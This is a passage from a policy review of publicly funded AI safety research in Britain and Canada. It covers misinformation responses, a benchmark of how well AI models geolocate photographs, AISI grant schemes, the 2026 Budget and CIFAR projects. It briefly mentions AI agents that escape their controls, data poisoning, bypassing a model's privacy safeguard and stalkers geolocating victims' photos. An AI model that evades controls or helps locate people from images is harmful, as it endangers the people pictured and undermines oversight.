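The thresholds would be the hardest part to set. Views are easy to count but don't reliably indicate danger. A fake missile strike with ten million views may have no consequences, while a post naming an innocent man in a small town could get him attacked after only a few hundred people read it. Officials would also need to decide quickly, when they know least. A government that contacts AI companies about what people are saying online will also face questions about censorship.

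There is little evidence about any of these measures. Stockwell told the Oversight Board that researchers still needed to study how well different responses work, and his examples show mainly that people will use a service if it is convenient. In Taiwan, users of the messaging app LINE can send a link to a chatbot that compares it with claims fact-checkers have already examined. They can also pass on anything new for a person to check. The chatbot handled more than 230,000 submissions about possible health falsehoods during the Covid-19 pandemic. Meta ran a similar service on WhatsApp during India's 2024 elections that let users check whether a video or voice message was made by AI. Stockwell suggested that Meta explore this approach further.

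The best-tested remedy is DebunkBot, a chatbot that other researchers built to argue with people about conspiracy theories. In a trial with about 2,000 people who believed at least one such theory, talking to it reduced their confidence in the theory by about 20%, and some of the reductions lasted up to two months. This result may not carry over to the first hours of a crisis, because DebunkBot can draw on years of evidence about an old conspiracy theory, but nobody has the facts to answer a rumour just after an attack.

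Software can also be useful at that stage. Stockwell describes the Social Media Analytics and Reporting Tool, which uses AI to sort posts. Researchers used it to trace how fast the Southport rumours spread and where in the country they were concentrated. The police or a local council could use those findings to send accurate information to the most affected towns first. However, the tool can't find a rumour until it has spread.

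By 6 December 2026 neither the government nor Ofcom was known to have responded publicly to the report. Stockwell discussed the subject with officials, charities and academics at the British Embassy in Warsaw, and journalists turned to the report when a new wave of fakes about Iran, Israel and the United Arab Emirates spread in 2026, but neither was a decision by someone with the power to carry out a recommendation. The team plans further work on whether terrorists could use chatbots to plan attacks, how AI could help to debunk rumours, and data poisoning, in which people plant false material for AI models to learn from.

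### Finding where a photograph was taken

*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed et al., 2025) tested how accurately AI can tell where a photograph was taken. The paper probably belongs to PRIV-LOC, which studies the same privacy problem and whose three leaders, Shoaib Ehsan, Jack Stilgoe and Michael Milford, are among the co-authors. But it can't count as one of the programme's outputs without a confirmed acknowledgement of the grant.

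Someone who posts a picture from a café may not realise that a stranger can use a chatbot to learn which district, or even which street, it shows. A stalker could find a victim this way, and a government could track its critics.

The researchers tested 25 models that can interpret pictures. They removed the hidden data that cameras attach to a file, so that each model had only the image. They asked each model to guess the country, city, neighbourhood and exact place, with coordinates, and to give its reasons. The main score is the percentage of photographs that a model placed within one kilometre of the true location.

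The researchers used four sets of photographs. One has 1,000 images chosen to resemble social media posts. Two came from the photo-sharing site Flickr and have 237 and 3,000 images. The fourth has 500 street-level images drawn at random from a worldwide collection. For this set, the table uses a looser standard of 100 kilometres.

| Model | Social media style, within 1 km | Larger Flickr set, within 1 km | Street level, within 100 km | Correct city, average of all sets |
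|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 61% | 19.1% | 11.6% | 36.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 60% | 12.5% | 4.0% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 50% | 14.8% | 9.6% | 33.0% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 37% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 41.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 36% | 6.9% | 2.0% | 29.0% |
| Idefics 80B (Hugging Face) | 5% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 20.2% |

The 61% figure needs some care because about 85% of the images in the social media set contain text, such as a shop sign or a street name. A model that reads the name of a restaurant may need no other clue. On the larger Flickr set, the same model came within a kilometre less than a fifth of the time, and on a random road it usually missed by more than 100 kilometres. These results are less alarming than the 61% figure, but they mean that a photograph of a high street is much riskier to post than one of a field.

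The 61% may also rest on fewer than the 1,000 images in the social media set. Every model's score on that set is a whole number, while scores on the other sets have decimals. This would happen if the researchers had used only 100 of the images. With 100 images, the margin of error on a score of 61% is nearly ten percentage points either way. Grainge and colleagues write that GPT-4.1 did significantly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a one-point gap is too small to support that. The larger gaps, such as the one between GPT-4.1 and Idefics, are reliable.

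OpenAI's o3 named the correct city more often than any other model, but on the social media set it did poorly at locating images to within one kilometre. This may be partly because it often gave no usable answer, apparently for about a third of the images. The missing answers could reflect a deliberate privacy safeguard or a failure to follow the required format. If they reflect a safeguard, o3's score is a poor measure of what the model could do for someone who bypassed it.

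Such safeguards would protect people from only some models. Qwen placed 36% of the social media images within a kilometre, and anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, where no company can see or block the request. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so someone with bad intentions probably has better tools now. Measures that protect the photograph or its owner would help whichever model a stalker used. For instance, a social network could warn users before they post a picture with a legible street sign, or offer to blur the sign.

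Ehsan's team promised to assess the risk and reduce it, but the paper only assesses it. A tested way to protect people would be more useful than either of the paper's two stated contributions, which are the comparison of models and an analysis of the social and ethical risks. The comparison is close to the model testing that AISI already did, while the analysis covers the systemic questions of who uses a model, for what, and under which rules.

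### Projects with known aims but no findings yet

Searches turned up no published findings from five other projects, but more is known about what two of them are doing.

Gina Neff's project on AI at work involves trade unions more closely than AISI's list of grantees suggested. Claudine Tinsman, a researcher on the team, is working with union leaders to design ways for staff to monitor the risks of AI in their own workplaces, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Claudine Tinsman*. They are working through the Trades Union Congress, the national federation of British unions. Workers may notice problems that managers miss, such as a scheduling system that leaves too few people on a night shift. The federation could spread a good method quickly because its member unions have representatives in many workplaces. No employer or union is known to be using a method from this project yet.

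CLIO, the project on language models in clinics, studies ambient scribes, according to a podcast summary (Francesca Tabor's *The Intelligence Layer*). An ambient scribe is software that drafts medical notes from what a doctor and patient say to each other. If it leaves out an allergy or writes down the wrong dose, the next doctor may act on the mistake without knowing that software made it. A useful study would count such errors and how many of them doctors catch before signing the notes.

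Newton's Tree, the company leading the project, already has a monitoring system for AI in hospitals. It tracks data quality, changes in a model's output, and changes in how staff use the model. Tracking staff use is particularly important for AI scribes, since doctors who check every line in the first week may hardly look by the tenth. The system gives the company a possible way to put its research into practice, which most university teams lack. The company also has a commercial interest in finding that hospitals need more monitoring, which is a good reason for it to publish its methods and data.

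The other three are Adel Bibi's project on agents that operate computers, Carl Macrae's on learning from AI incidents, and Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone's on agents in games. Of these, Macrae's may be the hardest to judge from publications alone, because he is designing a way to investigate AI failures that won't be properly tested until a regulator or company uses it after one.

### How many projects have published

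Searches by investigator and project title, up to 6 December 2026, covered seven of the 20 projects.

| Public record on 6 December 2026 | Projects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Findings with a confirmed link to the grant | The Alan Turing Institute | 1 |
| A research paper by the project's leaders, link to the grant unconfirmed | PRIV-LOC | 1 |
| No findings located in a single search for each | Bibi, Macrae, Miceli-Barone, Neff, Newton's Tree | 5 |
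| Not searched | The other 13, including the Health and Safety Executive's SAFEHAZ | 13 |

Some of the 13 projects may well have published, so any total for the whole programme would be a guess. The Turing project's public outputs are a policy report, a submission to the Oversight Board and a magazine article.

The lack of findings from five projects is weak evidence of failure. One search can miss a paper, especially if its title differs from the project's. The grants lasted 12 months, and a journal can take a year or more to review and publish an article. The Turing's centre writes policy reports, which it can publish as soon as they are ready, so it was likely to be among the first to publish. The grantees also had to send AISI a final report, so the institute may know much more about the results than the public does.

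## UK funding after the first grants

The second phase of the Systemic AI Safety Grants doesn't appear to have happened. Much larger sums have since gone to research on AI models and, from October 2026, to defences against biological and cyber threats. Ministers have explained why they want those defences, but there is no known official explanation for why the broader research stopped at 20 projects.

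### The missing second phase

The government had kept £4.5 million of the programme's £8.5 million for later phases. On its grants page in May 2026, the AI Security Institute still listed the competition as closed and mentioned no other round.

That page is weak evidence because AISI wasn't keeping it up to date. It still invited applicants for a different fund to a webinar held in June 2025. But a second phase would have needed a public call for proposals, and none had been found by early December 2026.

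It is also unclear what became of the £4.5 million. The Treasury limits how much unspent money a department can carry into the next year, so the programme may have lost it. Or AISI may have moved it into its Challenge Fund, which opened on 5 March 2025 and whose subjects include societal resilience.

If AISI did that, it departed from its original plan to learn from the first projects which subjects deserved larger grants. The Challenge Fund opened one month after those projects were due to start, when AISI could hardly have learned anything from them. Its maximum grant is also no larger than before, at £200,000.

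### How the Challenge Fund chooses projects

Applicants to the Challenge Fund first declare that they are eligible and submit a short expression of interest. AISI draws up a shortlist within two to four weeks. Each shortlisted team then works with a "research sponsor" from AISI, usually for about two weeks, to improve the proposal and complete the full application. AISI makes its decision within four weeks of receiving it. The process should take at most about ten weeks, roughly the time AISI had planned between the deadline for the systemic grants and the start of the projects.

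The Challenge Fund differs from the systemic grants mainly in that AISI helps shape the bids it later decides on. Applicants for the systemic grants wrote their bids without AISI's help, and outside reviewers and an expert panel judged them before AISI made its choice. AISI mentions no outside reviewers for the Challenge Fund on its grants page.

A sponsor who helps to design a project can improve it, because the sponsor may know that somebody has already run the proposed experiment, or that a small change would make the results useful to a government department. The sponsor is also more likely to use the findings, and AISI tells applicants that their research could feed into its testing of models and its policy advice.

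However, sponsors may become attached to bids they have worked on, which makes it harder for AISI to turn those bids down. Unusual ideas may also fail early for lack of a sponsor. If a sociologist proposed to study how council staff use AI to decide who gets housing, reviewers from the social sciences might recognise a strong proposal, but an institute that mainly tests models may have few people able to sponsor it. In 2024 AISI hoped to find good research groups it knew little about. The sponsor system better suits a funder that already knows what it wants, and AISI says one aim of the fund is to support research in line with its "strategic focus areas".

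The rules on who can apply also changed. Universities and non-profit organisations in other countries can now apply directly, without a British partner to lead the project. But AISI doesn't list companies among the eligible applicants, so a university or charity would apparently have to apply in place of Newton's Tree, the company that leads one of the first 20 projects.

Three of the fund's four themes (safeguards, control and alignment) are about models, and the fourth is about society. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, emphasised models at the launch, calling alignment and human oversight "two of the key open questions in technical AI safety", according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund*. The government's other reasons for the fund, protecting critical infrastructure and removing barriers to the use of AI, were closer to its reasons for the systemic grants.

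### The Alignment Project

AISI has raised far more money for research on models than it spent on the systemic grants. The first round of its Alignment Project awarded £27 million, nearly seven times the maximum total for the 20 systemic projects. The average grant was about £450,000, more than twice the maximum for a systemic grant.

The competition also attracted more applicants. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reported over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The winners work in eight countries, and their fields include mathematics, economics and cognitive science. One winner is LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its "Scientist AI" is meant to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own.

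Plenty of researchers wanted to do systemic research, so weak demand doesn't explain the gap in funding. The systemic programme received at least 15 applications for each grant, even though it required a British leader, while the Alignment Project received about 13. These figures don't measure the applications' quality, and AISI may have found fewer excellent proposals in the newer field.

The source of the money may be a better explanation. AI companies, foundations and other governments help pay for the Alignment Project, so the £27 million isn't all British public money. A company that sells AI models has much more use for research that makes them more reliable than for a study of how judges or council officials work with AI, so AISI would probably have had to pay for most of that kind of study itself. Griffin reported that a second round of the Alignment Project would open in the summer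 of 2026.

### The package of October 2026

AISI spends most of its money on things other than grants. The government gave it £240 million in the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes AISI as a directorate that does its own research on what advanced AI can do and how to reduce its risks. DSIT (2026), the science and technology department, counts the £240 million within its research budget for 2026–27 to 2029–30, which would average about £60 million a year. By July 2026 AISI had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models.

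John Healey, the chancellor, added to this in his first Budget, on 28 October. He had announced most of the new money four days earlier, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported two further security items on Budget day: a unit to deal with AI agents that escape their controls, and money for cyber security in public services.

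| Item | Cash | Purpose | Main type of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | AI tools to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments | Research in a new organisation |
| Other biosecurity work | £65 million | Surveillance, and medicines and vaccines against priority pathogens | Mixed |
| AISI | £120 million | Tests of new models, research and technical standards | AISI's own research and testing |
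| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy with AI | Operations |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyber defence by AI agents | £25 million challenge fund; the rest mainly operations |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Monitoring AI agents and responding to incidents | Operations |
| Cyber security in public services | £24 million | Protection of hospitals, schools and local authorities | Operations |
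| AI and jobs | £10 million a year | Understanding how AI will change work and how to prepare | Research |

Without the work on jobs, these items total £479 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) gives a lower total because it appeared before the two Budget-day items. Koopman's figure of more than £700 million for the whole package is higher because it includes industrial policy, such as £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies.

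All of this is promised money. Only the work on jobs has a yearly figure in the table, so we can't tell whether the government will spend the rest over two years or five. If AISI's extra £120 million covers the same four years as its existing £240 million, its budget will rise by half.

### How much of it is for research grants

Only £25 million of the £479 million is clearly open to outside applicants. This is the National Cyber Shield's challenge fund, which the Treasury intends for British "AI and cyber security innovators", so it will probably pay for new products more than academic studies. The fund is still about six times what AISI set aside for the first systemic grants.

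AISI could pass on some of its £120 million through the Challenge Fund or the Alignment Project, but the Treasury's description mentions only testing, research and standards. The AI Biosecurity Lab will work with universities and companies, but the government has not announced a grant competition for it.

Most of the cyber money is for operations. The new vulnerability centre will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure so that its owners can fix them. According to SecurityWeek, the National Cyber Shield would use AI agents across organisations inside and outside government. Some would act as attackers to find weaknesses, and others would repair the weaknesses and contain any break-ins. The Treasury also plans preparatory work on a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies could test such agents on essential services.

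This spending helps to fill the gap in cyber security that the first 20 projects left. A vulnerability centre can help a particular hospital within weeks, which a research grant rarely does. But the centre's findings may stay secret, unlike those of the systemic grantees, because a list of weaknesses in the power grid would help attackers.

There is some early evidence for the operational approach. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government says two pilots helped find and fix over a thousand "potential" vulnerabilities in its systems. It does not say how many were serious or how many its existing tools would have caught anyway, which limits what the number shows.

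### The AI Biosecurity Lab and its credits

The AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, whereas AISI is part of a government department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), its first two tasks will be to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. It will work with the national agencies for human health, animal and plant health, and defence science. It will also help the medicines regulator prepare for emergencies and for medicines designed by AI. A scientific advisory committee will support the lab, but the government hasn't yet named its members.

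The lab fits the definition of AI resilience because early detection and vaccines reduce the harm whichever AI model an attacker used. Both would also help against an outbreak with no connection to AI. The Cabinet Office says the lab will deal with a wide range of biological risks, "including those enabled by advances in AI", so some of its £100 million would be ordinary public health spending.

The government describes the AI biosecurity lab as having up to £300 million in backing, but up to £200 million of that is in-kind support rather than cash. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, also distinguishes this support from cash.

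The lab could use its credits to run models that search genetic data or suggest vaccine designs, but it will have to pay for staff, buildings and experiments with the £100 million in public money and the donations the government hopes philanthropists will make. If the lab can't afford enough experiments to test what the models suggest, it may never use all its credits.

The access may matter more to the lab than the credits. AI companies restrict what their public products will do in biology, because answers that help researchers could also help someone make a weapon. Researchers who work on dangerous pathogens may need models with fewer restrictions, which they can't buy without the companies' approval. The arrangement also leaves the lab dependent on two American companies. In the Treasury's announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on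 technology built overseas". The lab will also have partners in London, Google DeepMind and the life sciences company Basecamp Research, though DeepMind is American-owned.

### Why the government chose biology and cyber security

In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) made the general argument that protecting the public from a new technology takes institutions with expert staff as well as laws. He recalled that Parliament passed laws to protect children in the mills during the Industrial Revolution, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 the government appointed its first factory inspectors, four people for thousands of mills. Narayan also said he wanted Britain to become one of the hardest countries to attack with AI.

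The government can point to a growing threat in cyber security. In the *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (UK government, 2026), the minister said the National Cyber Security Centre had handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, more than double the number the year before. At the same time, in April, the UK government (2026) promised £90 million over three years for cyber resilience. The incident figure doesn't show how many involved AI. SecurityWeek reports that finding a weakness can now take minutes instead of weeks, and that attackers exploit weaknesses far faster than defenders can repair them. It also quotes the centre as saying that it has not yet seen an attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish.

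The case for the biosecurity money depends more on what might happen. The Cabinet Office says AI could make harmful work in biology easier, but it gave no estimate of how much easier when it announced the lab. The argument is still reasonable, because a single engineered outbreak could kill a very large number of people and a country can't build a detection system after one has begun.

The government says that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies it is organised to handle, and that dealing with one will take new expertise. The National Agentic Security Unit is one result of this concern.

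The Treasury also argues that people and businesses will adopt AI, and investors will put money into Britain, only if essential services can withstand these threats. Peter Kyle made much the same economic argument for the systemic grants in 2024, though the government has since changed what it funds.

### Whether priorities have moved

Funding has moved towards biological and cyber threats. In 2024, AISI's sample topics ranged from schools and courts to insurance. Two years later, biosecurity has £165 million and the three cyber items have £154 million. The security items cover schools and hospitals as networks to protect from attack, but include nothing specifically for misinformation, AI in the courts, or doctors' and teachers' reliance on chatbots.

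Comparing £165 million with £4 million exaggerates the change in ministers' priorities, though, because a laboratory or a national monitoring centre costs far more than a year-long study. The government also gave cyber-attacks as one of its main examples when it announced the systemic grants. The competitions for outside researchers and companies are a fairer comparison. The first, in 2024, was entirely about AI in society. The Challenge Fund made society one of four themes, the Alignment Project left it out, and the £25 million fund of 2026 is for cyber security. By that measure, the shift began in early 2025, well before the new Budget, and was initially towards research on models.

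The main exception is the £10 million a year for research on employment, which is more than the government ever earmarked for the whole systemic programme. The Treasury presents it as an answer to workers' fears that AI will replace them. It hasn't said who will do the research or whether universities can apply for the money.

The government would probably reply that it is dealing with other social harms through legislation. Narayan listed a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and a planned social media ban for under-16s. But his own example of the mills suggests that legislation isn't enough, because laws fail without experts who understand what is going on inside the factories. By the same reasoning, a government that wants to protect pupils or patients from bad uses of AI will need people who know how schools and hospitals use it. The systemic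 grants were a cheap way to start studying that use.

The first grants could still inform the new policy on one subject, incident reporting. The government is considering how organisations should identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Carl Macrae's project at Nottingham is designing a way to investigate such incidents, so its results would be useful if officials receive them before settling the rules.

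## Canada's AI safety research programme

The Canadian government lets CIFAR, a research institute in Toronto, make the final choice of projects, whereas in Britain a government body did so. CIFAR announced 24 AI safety projects between June 2025 and March 2026. Judging by their titles, nine are mainly about society and 15 about models. One of the nine has produced software that a disinformation analyst now uses in his work. Another is building a tool to detect fake evidence in court, but it didn't help the first two times a researcher tried it outside the laboratory.

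The Canadian government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) on 12 November 2024 with C$50 million over five years (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). CAISI is an office in the industry department, and its research has two streams. The National Research Council, a public research body, carries out projects on government priorities, such as cyber security. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity, funds projects that researchers propose.

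CIFAR's share is C$27 million (roughly £15 million), from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029. The record of the agreement in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists the government's expected results as new knowledge and skills, collaboration, resources for policymakers, trained researchers and knowledge transfer. The list includes no measure of harm prevented. CIFAR could achieve all of these results through good papers and well-trained staff, even if no court or hospital changed its practices.

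### Small projects and larger teams

CIFAR gives two main kinds of grant. A Catalyst Project tests a new idea over a year or two. A Solution Network is a team of up to six core members with two years to build something and put it to use.

| Round | Announced | Projects | Money for each | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Projects, first cohort | June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 | 1 year |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 | 2 years |
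| Alignment Project (Canadian part) | February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 | 1 year, with a possible second |
| Catalyst Projects, second cohort | March 2026 | 8 | Up to C$140,000 | Up to 2 years |

In 2026 CIFAR invited bids for up to three more Solution Networks, on synthetic content (material that AI has made or altered) and on AI safety in the Global South. According to Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2026), CIFAR would not consider proposals that mainly sought new knowledge or that offered only a technical fix, such as a better algorithm. A team that wanted to count how often fake recordings reach Canadian courts would therefore need other funding, perhaps a Catalyst grant, even though the figure would be useful to anyone building a detector.

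CIFAR's spending figures mostly represent money promised rather than money paid out. In *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, published on CIFAR's website, Davidson (2026) wrote that the programme "deployed" C$2.4 million in 2025. That equals the full value of the first ten Catalyst grants and the two networks, but the networks started only in November and will receive their money over two years. By the time about a third of the agreement's term had passed, the 2026 awards had brought the total to about C$4.1 million, or 15% of the budget. CIFAR also has other costs. Its review of 2025 features work on companion chatbots at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, and tests of 11 models at Toronto's Vector Institute, neither of which is among the 12 grants.

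### Who chooses the work

The government sets the broad priorities and CIFAR turns them into competitions. CAISI's priorities include synthetic content, alignment, the real-world effects of complex AI systems, and ways to govern risk. CIFAR is advised by a Research Council, which it says is made up of researchers and representatives of CIFAR and the National Research Council, the government's research body. Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto direct the programme. In *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025), they said they would begin with known and emerging risks and leave aside the longer-term danger that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival.

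The council and outside experts score the proposals. For the second cohort, CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) gave 35% of the marks to potential impact on society and 25% to originality and significance. The applicants' research record and the project's feasibility counted for 15% each, and the mix of disciplines for 10%. The lead researcher had to be an expert in the social sciences or humanities. CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects and funded eight.

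Having a standing institute choose the projects makes it harder for ministers to block an awkward one. It is also quick. CIFAR already knew the country's AI researchers and announced its first grants within seven months of CAISI's launch. But an institute may keep funding the people it knows. Each of the first ten teams includes at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post that CIFAR itself supports (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). In the second cohort, CIFAR identifies a Chair on only two of the eight teams. The new rule about lead researchers probably explains most of the change.

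### Fake evidence in court

One of the two Solution Networks is trying to build a free, open-source tool that helps judges, clerks and people without a lawyer decide whether a piece of evidence is genuine. The network is directed by Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto and Maura Grossman, a lawyer who is now a research professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo. Its grant is C$700,000, according to *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025).

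Wilbur (2026) explains in *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework* that Grossman separates two problems. In the first, both sides agree that somebody used AI, for instance to enhance a video, but disagree about whether the software is reliable. Courts can deal with this under their existing rules for scientific evidence. The harder problem arises when one parent in a custody dispute produces a recording of the other screaming at the children, and the other parent says it never happened. Most families cannot pay an expert to examine the file, and the tool is meant for cases like theirs.

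The team began by collecting real documents and images and pairing each with a closely matched fake. Without close matches, a detector might learn to recognise differences in subject or lighting that have nothing to do with forgery. The team wants the tool to give a confidence score and its reasons, such as an odd shadow or a time stamp that doesn't fit, and plans contests in which outsiders try to get forgeries past the tool. *A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence*, by McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues, describes the team's dataset and standard test for photographic evidence.

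By late October 2026, near the project's halfway point, the team had a system in which several detection algorithms vote on whether material is AI-generated. In *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (Loriggio, 2026), Grossman said that she had tried it twice in real-life situations and that both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be useful.

Two attempts are too few to judge the tool by, but the way it failed is somewhat reassuring, because a confident wrong answer could send somebody to jail. Grossman had said at the start that courts need a tool that "knows when it's not sure about its output". However, if the system is unsure about most real recordings, it won't help the judge. Real files are probably harder to assess because people compress them, crop them and forward them through messaging apps, which can destroy the traces a detector looks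 for.

The team has also said that a tool that got 50 to 70% of the way to ruling out synthetic content would be a big advance. Whether it would be depends on how often the tool flags genuine recordings as fake. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 disputed recordings are fake, and that the tool catches 70% of the fakes but also flags 10% of the genuine recordings. It would flag 35 fakes and 95 genuine recordings, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong. A court could use such a warning as a reason to examine a recording of abuse more closely, but not to throw it out.

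### CIPHER and foreign disinformation

CIPHER is the furthest along of the society projects. It received C$100,000 in the first cohort to help analysts keep up with foreign disinformation. Matthew Taylor, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina lead the project. The software scans foreign media sites for dubious claims, which a human fact-checker then assesses. In February 2026 it covered only Russian campaigns, and Chinese-language ones were next, according to the Calgary Journal's *Canadian researchers develop AI tool to fight online disinformation* (2026).

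Marcus Kolga, who runs the monitoring group DisinfoWatch, told The Kyiv Independent that analysis that used to take him half a day to a day now takes a few hours with the software (*Canadian AI software could flip Russia's disinformation war on Europe*). He called the tool "scarily accurate" but gave no error rate. The time saving is one user's estimate, and Kolga has a stake in the software because he helps guide its algorithm and review its output, and his group co-wrote its first commercial report.

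The report was commercial because the researchers had set up a company, Cipher AI, in October 2025, four months after CIFAR announced the grant. The company published its findings in May 2026. According to BetaKit's *Meet the AI company tracking the foreign actors stoking Alberta separatism*, Russian and American sources were amplifying the movement for Alberta to leave Canada, though disinformation had not created it. McQuinn said most of the disinformation about Alberta now came from the United States. The company was exploring pilot projects with government and business. Amii, the Edmonton AI institute where Taylor is a fellow, says that CIPHER has attracted early-stage investment.

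CIFAR deserves only part of the credit for the tool. According to the Kyiv Independent's article from early 2026, the project began three years earlier, before CIFAR's safety programme existed. The grant may have sped up the work, and James Benoit, a CIFAR-supported postdoctoral researcher, has contributed to it, but the team might well have built the tool anyway.

Clifton van der Linden, a political scientist at McMaster University whose laboratory is developing a similar tool, is wary of giving a company the authority to decide what is true. He told BetaKit that people choose the settings of such software, and that a company that seeks profit or is open to government influence may choose badly. Alberta illustrates the risk, because separation is a legitimate political cause and the federal government, a possible customer, opposes it. McQuinn responds that the company looks for manipulation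 of the debate and does not object to the debate itself. Outsiders would need to see the company's criteria and mistakes to check this.

### Correcting false beliefs in English and French

Jean-François Godbout, of Mila and the Université de Montréal, leads a project testing how well AI can correct factual misconceptions among English- and French-speaking Canadians. Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, says the team will run experiments in both languages, study whether it is ethical to tailor an AI's answers to the way a person thinks, and design teaching modules. The grant is at most C$140,000. Two team members, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, also worked on the DebunkBot trial, so the project extends a method that has already reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

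The team plans to build its findings into open-source tools such as Veracity. A user types in a claim, and Veracity searches the web, scores how likely the claim is to be true and explains why. The paper *Veracity* (Curtis, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2025) described the tool nine months before CIFAR announced the grant, so the tool is a starting point for the project rather than a result. The French half of the experiments should be especially useful, because a correction that works in English may fail in French if the system finds fewer good sources on a Quebec rumour.

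Another project in the same cohort, led by Semra Sevi and Can Mekik at the University of Toronto, is studying the risk that persuasive chatbots could spread falsehoods. The researchers will survey a representative sample of voters several times and compare people who talk to a chatbot repeatedly with people who talk to it once. If familiarity makes voters easier to persuade, a fact-checking companion would become more effective over time, but its errors would also do more damage.

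### Indigenous oversight of AI

Victoria Lemieux of the University of British Columbia is working with Indigenous partners on a way for communities to oversee the AI that affects them. Existing safety frameworks often overlook these communities' rights and their control over their own data. Her team's grant is worth up to C$140,000.

The team treats AI safety as a common-pool resource, like a fishery that any of its users can ruin. The economist Elinor Ostrom found that communities can manage such resources well under rules they make and enforce themselves. The team will combine her theory with the Great Law of Peace, the founding constitution of the Haudenosaunee Confederacy. It will test the resulting model in a "living lab", using decentralised technology that protects privacy.

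The comparison with a fishery fits data better than AI models. A community can decide who may use its health records or recordings of its language, and can notice when someone breaks the rules, but it can't easily inspect an AI model that a company runs abroad. The Haudenosaunee model may not suit every First Nation, since others have their own legal traditions. The living lab could show whether the approach gives a community real power to refuse or change an AI system, which would be more useful than a set of agreed principles.

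### Society and models in the portfolio

| Round | Mainly society | Mainly models |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Projects, first cohort | 3 | 7 |
| Solution Networks | 1 | 1 |
| Alignment Project | 0 | 4 |
| Catalyst Projects, second cohort | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 15 |

This count classifies projects by title. The society column includes projects on AI in particular workplaces, such as automated chemistry laboratories. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes the four Alignment Project grants, which are plainly about models. One, for example, deals with the statistics of very rare failures. Projects in the society column account for about 40% of the money, much the same as their share of the projects.

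"Performative empathy and deceptive alignment" examines how a chatbot's show of sympathy affects trust and medical judgement, although its title suggests a study of models. The second Solution Network, on dialect bias, is building tests and fixes for models that mistake Nigerian Pidgin for offensive language, but the harm it aims to prevent is censorship and discrimination against Pidgin speakers. CIFAR presents all eight projects in the second cohort as focused on effects on society. By that classification, 12 of the portfolio's 24 projects focus on society.

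The government's more recent funding has favoured work on AI models. In June 2026, it promised CAISI another C$50 million. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* assigns this money to tracking risks, technical research and model evaluations, but doesn't give CIFAR's share. Three months later, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (Yoon, 2026) reported that the government was putting C$150 million into LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, to help it build a new kind of AI model. The C$150 million is more than five times CIFAR's budget for the whole programme up to 2029.

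## The AI Safety Fund, paid for by AI companies and foundations

The AI Safety Fund pools money from rival AI companies and charitable foundations and gives it to outside researchers. It has mainly paid them to measure what AI models can do. Seven of the 11 projects in its latest round seem to do this. Only one, at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), clearly aims at a defence that would work whichever AI model an attacker used.

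### Who pays and who runs it

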